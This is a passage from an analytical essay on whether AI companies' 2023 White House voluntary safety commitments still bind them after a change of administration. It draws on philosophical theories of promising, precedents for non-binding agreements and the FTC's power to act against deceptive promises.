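A law is harder to undo than a pledge, but it is not permanent. Trump's EPA could reopen the car standards, but it had to follow a public procedure, and in March 2017 it gave itself until April 2018 to reach a new decision. The British health department, by contrast, needed only one message to stop asking for reports. Laws and pledges can also work together. The Netherlands had a mandatory limit on salt in bread during its voluntary health programme, so the most measurable part of the work did not depend on goodwill. Even the threat of a law may help, since British salt intake fell fastest when ministers were threatening one.

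### How much these cases can prove

Six cases can't show which of these features makes a pledge last. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover only a few. The features also tend to occur together. The Fair Labor Association had an independent board, outside monitors, yearly renewals and customers who insisted on membership, so its survival alone can't show which of them it needed.

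The choice of cases is also biased toward pledges that lasted, because all of them are well documented, and pledges that vanish quickly usually don't get evaluations or anniversary histories. A fair sample would include many more forgotten announcements. It is also unclear whether outside inspectors cause companies to keep their promises, since the companies that agree to pay for inspectors may be the ones that meant to comply anyway.

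Survival is also a poor measure of success. The Dutch programme lasted longer than the British one, but Bekker and colleagues chose not to assess whether either made people healthier. The salt study is more useful here because it tracked what people ate as supervision of the same industry changed. If its estimate is roughly right, most of the damage came while a voluntary scheme was officially still running, several years before anyone noticed it had gone.

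## Who may declare a pledge lapsed, superseded or still binding?

Nobody has clear authority to declare the 2023 White House commitments over. A new president could probably free the companies from what they owed the government, such as sharing information with it, but not from what they promised the public. A company can announce that it is leaving, but on most theories of promising it can't release itself from its commitments. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that still advertises a promise it has stopped keeping, whichever president brokered it, but the commission would be deciding whether the company misled its customers, not whether the promise still held.

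The older pledges in other industries give little guidance, because most faded without anyone announcing that they had ended. The philosophy of promising is more useful, since philosophers have argued for centuries about who can release a person from a promise.

### Why the recipient matters

People owe most moral duties, such as the duty not to harm, to everyone. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains, the person who makes a promise (the promisor) owes it only to those who received it (the promisees). Ordinarily only the promisee can release the promisor. Ronquist's *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking* takes this to be how people understand the promises they make. If Ann promises to drive Ben to the airport, Ben can release her from the promise, but neither Ann nor her sister can.

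Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a promise gives the promisee a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over one part of the promisor's conduct. On that view, if Ann has promised Ben a lift, Ben decides whether she has to drive, even if he doesn't much need it.

T. M. Scanlon bases the duty on expectations. Under his Principle F, Ann must drive Ben if she has deliberately led him to expect it, knows he wants to be sure of it, and has tried to assure him with good reason to think she succeeded. Both must also know all this about each other. The duty then holds unless Ben consents to her not driving or she has some special justification. Ann can wrong Ben even if he loses nothing. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, so on her theory Ann wrongs Ben only if he planned around the lift and suffered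 when she didn't provide it.

Margaret Gilbert argues that the two sides create a promise together. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) contrasts this with a personal decision, which a person can drop by changing their mind. People become jointly committed when they openly tell each other they are ready to be, and after that they can normally cancel the commitment only together. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) applies the same rule to any joint activity, so each person needs the others' agreement to leave early.

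The recipient's consent matters under all these theories, but the 2023 text names no recipient. The companies could have made their promises to Biden personally, to the presidency, to the United States as a state, to the public or to one another.

### A later president calls the pledges void

Suppose a later president posts a statement that the 2023 commitments are void. The statement could be an opinion that the promises have already ended, in which case it counts for no more than any other careful reader's opinion. It could also be meant to release the companies from their promises, in which case its effect depends on who received those promises.

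If Biden received the commitments personally, the statement changes nothing. He could still release the companies as a private citizen, and no later president could. That result is odd, and it becomes odder after his death, when nobody could release them. This reading also has little support in the text, since Biden gained nothing personally from Adobe's watermarks.

If the companies made their promises to the presidency, the power to release them passed to Trump with the office in January 2025, and a later president would inherit it. The statement would then free every signatory from the day it was made, but it wouldn't excuse any earlier failure to keep a promise.

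The result is probably the same if the recipient was the United States, because the president normally speaks for the country in dealings with outsiders. Congress could object with some force, though, since it is also part of the state. Until somebody released the companies, their promises would have carried over unchanged from Biden to Trump, because a state remains the same state after an election.

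If the companies made their pledges to the public, a president who declares the pledges void is releasing the companies from something they owe to other people. The president might reply that voters elected him or her to act for them, and this view has some philosophical support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Albrecht's argument that parents who promise a young child a good education can also accept the promise on the child's behalf, because they are already responsible for the child. A government might similarly accept a promise for its citizens and later waive it. But people expect a guardian who waives a child's rights to do so for the child's good, and a president who declared the pledges void to help the industry would not be acting as a guardian. Many of the people the pledges protect also can't vote in American elections.

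The last possibility is that the signatories made their promises to one another. In that case a president could not release them, because each company would need the agreement of the rest. This theory fits most of the 2023 commitments badly, because the companies joined at three different times and nothing shows that any of them addressed the promises to the others. It better fits the pledge to share information about dangerous capabilities, which the companies could hardly carry out alone.

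| Who received the promise | Would a later president's statement release the companies? | Who else could release them? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden personally | No | Biden |
| The presidency | Yes | Nobody |
| The United States | Probably | Perhaps Congress, by passing a law |
| The public | No, unless the president can waive the promise on its behalf | Nobody, in practice |
| The other signatories | No | All the signatories together |

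The most sensible answer depends on whom the pledge benefits. Companies promised to share certain information with governments, and a government that doesn't want the information can waive that pledge. But the reports on new models are for users and the public, and bug bounties are for outside researchers and people whom a flaw could hurt. A president has no obvious right to waive those pledges on their behalf.

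The Joint Commitment of 2026 comes closer to a promise among the signatories. Most of it describes what each company "should" do, but as Connor Martin noticed in the Council on Foreign Relations article, the companies wrote near the end that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". They promised to do this together, so each of the six has a claim on the other five. Trump also signed it, and his successor could perhaps withdraw the presidency, but that would not release the companies from their promise to one another.

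### Can anyone make a promise to the public?

The best objection to treating the public as the recipient comes from a story by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, retold in *Promises to Unidentified Individuals* (Osmola 2018). People worried about population growth pick a stranger's name from the telephone directory, and each sends the stranger a postcard promising to have no more than two children. It would be odd if they then needed the stranger's permission to have a third. Fried concludes that they have made vows rather than promises, because the stranger never accepted anything.

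Osmola goes further and argues that none of the three main kinds of theory he considers allows promises to unidentified people. Two of them base promising on respect for the other person as an autonomous individual, and he thinks nobody can show that kind of respect to someone they can't identify. The third explains promises by the social benefits of the practice, and he is inclined to reach the same conclusion there. Whether a pledge is a promise or a vow matters because a promise has a promisee who can require the promisor to perform, and a vow does not.

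Unlike the postcard writers, the companies in 2023 were answering a request from an elected government, made in the name of public safety, and they sold products to many of the people concerned. The philosopher Hallie Liberto, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a promisee can accept a promise after the obligation has begun, even if nobody had specified that promisee at the time. A hospital that chose a model in 2024 partly because its developer had promised outside testing could count as accepting that promise.

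If Osmola is right after all, a president can't release the companies by taking the recipient's place, because a vow has no recipient. Some philosophers think that certain vows can't be revoked. The public would lose its right to demand that the companies keep their pledges, but could still criticise them if they didn't.

### Do non-binding arrangements pass to the next administration?

The nearest legal comparison is with non-binding agreements between countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) distinguishes treaties, which need the Senate's consent, from executive agreements, which don't, and from "political commitments", which bind the United States under neither domestic nor international law. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) write in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that non-binding agreements increasingly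 overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

The best-known test was the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which Obama made as a political commitment. Ubaldi argues that Trump therefore had no obligation to honour it. He cites the law professor Curtis Bradley, who wrote that a country that breaks a political commitment incurs no legal responsibility. Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. Prompted by later efforts to revive it, Inkstick's *The Leftovers Part I* discusses how much a new administration owes to the agreements of the old one. The answer was clear for treaties, at least in theory, but less formal agreements faced an "increasingly murky future".

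If a signatory cited Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal to argue that the 2023 commitments had ended, the comparison would cover only what Biden's White House had undertaken to do. Trump withdrew a promise his own country had made to Iran, whereas the companies made the promises in 2023. Britain, France and Germany also maintained after the American withdrawal that the deal was still in force among the remaining parties, so one government's exit did not automatically free everyone else.

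A new government can take over a non-binding arrangement just by continuing it, without any legal step. Trump's Commerce Department kept the AI testing agreements and then renegotiated them, and Labour kept the Seoul commitments.

### Ending a pledge, ruling on it and criticising it

The power to end a pledge is separate from the power to rule on whether it has ended, and anyone can criticise a company without having either. With a lease, for example, a landlord can release a tenant, and a judge can decide whether the lease has expired. A neighbour can complain about the noise, but even a justified complaint doesn't change the lease.

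Gilbert also distinguishes standing from justification. The parties to a joint commitment have standing to demand that the others keep it and to rebuke them if they don't, but doing so may be unjustified in the circumstances. For example, a signatory that had closed its own bug bounty might have standing to rebuke another for doing the same, but the other could fairly reply that its critic had closed one too.

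| Claimant | Can it end the pledge? | Can it rule on whether the pledge has ended? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor government | Only the parts owed to the government | No | Washington silent on the 2023 text; a British minister expected companies to keep the Seoul commitments but assessed none of them |
| Former officials | No, unless the promise was personal | No, but they can give evidence of what the text meant | Little public follow-up since leaving office |
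| Signatory | Not by itself, on most theories | Only for its own purposes | Some reaffirmations and no known renunciation |
| Legislators | Yes, by passing regulations that meet the duration clause | Perhaps, by saying so in a law | New state laws on frontier AI; a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments |
| Regulators and courts | No | Only where a case depends on it | No known case about the 2023 pledges |
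| Co-signatories | Only together, and only if they promised one another | No | No known public complaint against another signatory |
| Outside monitors | No | No | Scores for all sixteen companies; discovery of Anthropic's page removal |

The former officials who negotiated the 2023 text presumably know whether they meant only federal regulations to end it, and they could help more than they have by saying publicly what they meant. Their statement would be good evidence, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because whoever makes a promise has to do what their words led others to expect, whatever the negotiators privately intended. Biden's former staff also have an obvious reason to say that their work is still in force.

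A signatory knows the most about its own conduct, but it has an interest in whether its pledge still binds it. Its statements deserve more weight when they go against that interest, as they did when Anthropic and Amazon gave their reassurances in early 2025 under a hostile administration. Neither statement was quite a new promise, but each gave the public a fresh reason to expect the company to keep its pledge. Both companies would therefore find it hard to argue now that their pledges ended when Biden left office.

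The companies agreed in advance to only one way of ending the 2023 commitments, and it depends on legislators, because the duration clause ties the end of the commitments to new regulations. If a federal AI law stated that it covered substantially the same issues as the commitments, few people would dispute that the companies were free of them. Without such a statement, legislators can mostly just criticize, by holding hearings and asking ministers awkward questions.

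The signatories have the weakest claim to end the pledges. If all sixteen companies voted to cancel them, almost everyone would think the companies had broken their word. This is a good reason to think they weren't promising only one another, since in that case they could release each other by unanimous vote. Co-signatories could still be useful critics because they understand the work, but a company that accuses a rival invites the same scrutiny of itself.

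Outside monitors have no formal power, but their evidence is the most useful. Wang and colleagues note that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep, so someone has to keep copies and compare them. A monitor's findings matter only if other people trust its methods. Two monitors can reach different conclusions, and nobody has to accept either.

### What the Federal Trade Commission could do

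The Federal Trade Commission can act when a company's broken promise misleads consumers, regardless of who received the promise. The law firm Kelley Drye argued for using this power four days after the July 2023 announcement, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023). The companies had affirmed the pledges in public, and some had repeated them on their own websites. The commission can act on promises made in blog posts or at public forums, as well as in privacy policies. It considers the overall impression on a reasonable consumer, so a company can't rely entirely on loose wording.

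The same article acknowledges that many of the pledges are vague or concern future actions, but it considers the promises to test models and to report their capabilities and limitations specific enough to enforce immediately. It also notes that most of the commission's privacy cases have settled, so judges have ruled on relatively few.

Two data agreements between the United States and the European Union show how the FTC treats a promise after the arrangement behind it collapses. American companies that joined could bring Europeans' personal data to the United States if they promised to protect it to an agreed standard. Europe's top court struck down the first agreement, Safe Harbor, in October 2015. After Privacy Shield replaced it, the FTC wrote in its *Update on the U.S.-EU Safe Harbor Framework* that it still expected companies to meet their obligations for data they had already transferred.

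In July 2020 the court also struck down Privacy Shield, which more than 5,000 companies had used. The Commerce Department announced that the ruling did not relieve companies of their obligations, according to Covington's *US Regulators Continue to Administer and Enforce the Privacy Shield* (2020). FTC chairman Joseph Simons told senators "We are going to enforce" the companies' promises, according to Bloomberg Law's *Doomed Data Transfer Pact Must Be Honored, FTC's Simons Says* (2020). The Obama administration had negotiated Privacy Shield and Trump had appointed Simons, but the change of president did not affect whether the promises counted.

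The commission's settlement with the data centre company NTT that year is closer to the AI case. NTT's Privacy Shield certification lapsed in January 2018, and the commission accused the company of misrepresenting its participation after that (Millar and Marshall, 2020). NTT could not use the lapse as a defence, because the accusation depended on it.

A case over the 2023 commitments would be harder to bring. The commission could check whether a company had a Privacy Shield certificate, but nobody certifies that a company is following the White House text. The commission would have to prove a specific failure, for example that a company still displayed the pledge after closing its only bug bounty. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot for its developer's insider-threat programme. In 2026 comments to the commission, the International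 Center for Law & Economics pointed out that a deception case ordinarily needs a material statement, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers.

A case based on business customers is more promising, because a bank that builds a service on a developer's model has good reason to read the developer's safety promises. During the Biden years, the FTC warned companies that sell access to their models that they must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

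Trump's commission has narrower aims but hasn't given up this power. Holland & Knight (2026) describe its current approach as limiting theories that might slow AI innovation while continuing to police deceptive commercial practices. On 1 July 2026, acting on Trump's executive order of December 2025, the commission proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their models' answers towards undisclosed ideological goals (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026). Because the proposal targets undisclosed goals, a signatory that adjusts its models to reduce bias could have a reason to leave the 2023 text on its website.

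The commission advised companies leaving Privacy Shield to "immediately change what you say on your website". A signatory that has stopped keeping the 2023 commitments would be wise to do the same. It would then be much safer from a deception case, although customers who had relied on the earlier text might still have a complaint. The company would still not be keeping its promise, however. Consumer law punishes a company for pretending to keep a pledge, which it can avoid by admitting that it doesn't. Removing the text while still following it, as Anthropic said it was doing in early 2025, carries little legal risk but makes it harder to hold the company to its word.

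State attorneys general have almost the same powers under their own laws, as the Kelley Drye article notes. They don't answer to the president, so a president who wanted the commission to leave the companies alone could not order California to do the same.

### Did the pledges die with their audience?

The case that the pledges no longer bind starts from the expectation theories, which hold that a promise binds because somebody is counting on it. By now hardly anyone is counting on these pledges. The officials who wanted the assurance have left, their successors never asked for it, and most people who use AI have never heard of the commitments. Under Principle F, the promisee has to know about the promise, so it is hard to see how a company could owe anything to a person who doesn't.

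The usual reply is that the companies made the promises in public and that people relied on them. It is easy to show that the promises were public, and harder to show that people relied on them. Researchers and journalists certainly used the text to judge companies, but we would need better evidence to show that a hospital bought a model, or that Congress delayed a law, because of it. Anyone who accepts Thomson's theory should therefore have doubts about the reply.

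It works better on Scanlon's theory, which doesn't require a loss. Principle F would cover people who knew about the pledges and wanted the assurance, such as business customers who read them and campaigners who had asked for them. They are a small part of the public, but a promise still counts if it was made to only a few thousand people. These people were never part of the government, so a change of president did not remove them.

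Expectation theories have a well-known weakness that also counts against the companies. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If lost expectations ended the duty, the friend could escape his promises by being unreliable. Similarly, a company could stop publishing its model reports, wait until people gave up on them, and then argue that nobody expected any. Most people also think a promise to someone who has since died can still bind, even though the dead expect nothing, and Biden's departure from office is a much weaker reason to forget a promise than a death.

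### Can a company release itself by leaving openly?

Another position is that each pledge binds a company until it publicly withdraws. Everyone would then know which companies were still committed, but each company could release itself from its own promise. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that "he that can bind, can release", so a person bound only to himself isn't bound at all. A company that can withdraw whenever it likes is in nearly the same position.

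Molina's *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* (2023) has the best answer to this. He compares an obligation to a lock. Only the recipient of a promise holds a key, whereas both parties to what he calls a commitment have one. His main example is sexual fidelity between partners. While the arrangement lasts, each partner owes the other fidelity and may rightly blame the other for cheating, but either can end the arrangement by telling the other. On this view, an obligation can be real even though the person under it is free to end it.

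The White House text uses the word "commitments" throughout, but Molina gives that word a special meaning, and the companies can't invoke his theory just because the word appears in the text. The duration clause suggests that they made promises in the ordinary sense. If any signatory could leave by giving notice, there would have been little reason to specify that the pledges last until regulations arrive. The purpose of the pledges also counts against letting a company release itself. They were meant to reassure people that companies would test their models even when testing was expensive or a rival was ahead, and they would provide little reassurance if a company could cancel in those circumstances.

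The Seoul text gives companies more room by letting them change their approach if they explain the change publicly, which is close to what Molina describes. But that freedom covers how a company carries out the commitments, and the text has no equivalent sentence about abandoning them.

Even on Molina's theory, a company has to tell the other side that it is withdrawing. Quietly deleting a web page or letting a programme run down would not be enough. An open withdrawal is therefore better than a silent one on every theory, if only because customers can respond to it, but it doesn't prove that the company was entitled to withdraw.

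### Do changed circumstances excuse the companies?

A signatory might accept all this and still argue that circumstances have changed since 2023. It signed when the White House wanted safety pledges, its main rivals were signing too, and binding law seemed to be on the way. xAI has since become a serious competitor without joining the 2023 commitments, Chinese developers are only months behind, and the government has attacked some of the work the pledges require.

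Nearly every theory of promising allows some excuses. Scanlon's principle has an exception for special justification, and John Rawls included "excusing conditions" in his rule of promising. But Hobbes argued that a fact that didn't stop someone from making a promise can't later excuse them from keeping it, so the excuse must be something new.

Very little on the companies' list was new in that sense. The companies were already competing hard in July 2023. A presidential election was due in November 2024, and Trump had been a candidate for eight months. A company that wanted its pledge to depend on the election result, or on every rival signing, could have asked for a sentence saying so. General Motors had done much the same in 2011 when it reserved the right to contest the later part of the car standards.

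Commercial pressure is a particularly weak excuse for breaking a pledge. Joseph Raz, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, argues that a promise gives the person who made it a reason to disregard most of the ordinary reasons for breaking it. A company that promised to test its models, then skipped the tests because a competitor was about to release a model, would be acting on the kind of reason the promise was supposed to rule out.

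Real hardship doesn't automatically end a promise. On the traditional view that Molina describes, a promise that has become unfairly burdensome may give the recipient a good reason to release the promisor, but the decision still belongs to the recipient. A small signatory such as Inflection could ask to be released if it can no longer afford regular outside testing. The recipient is probably the public, so the company would have to ask publicly, and no institution exists to answer the request.

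The most defensible excuses are narrow. Models can now break into well-defended computer networks, so a full account of a new model's abilities could help attackers, a risk few people had to worry about in 2023. That could justify leaving some test results out of a public report, but not withholding the whole report. It has no bearing on whether the company still pays people who find flaws.
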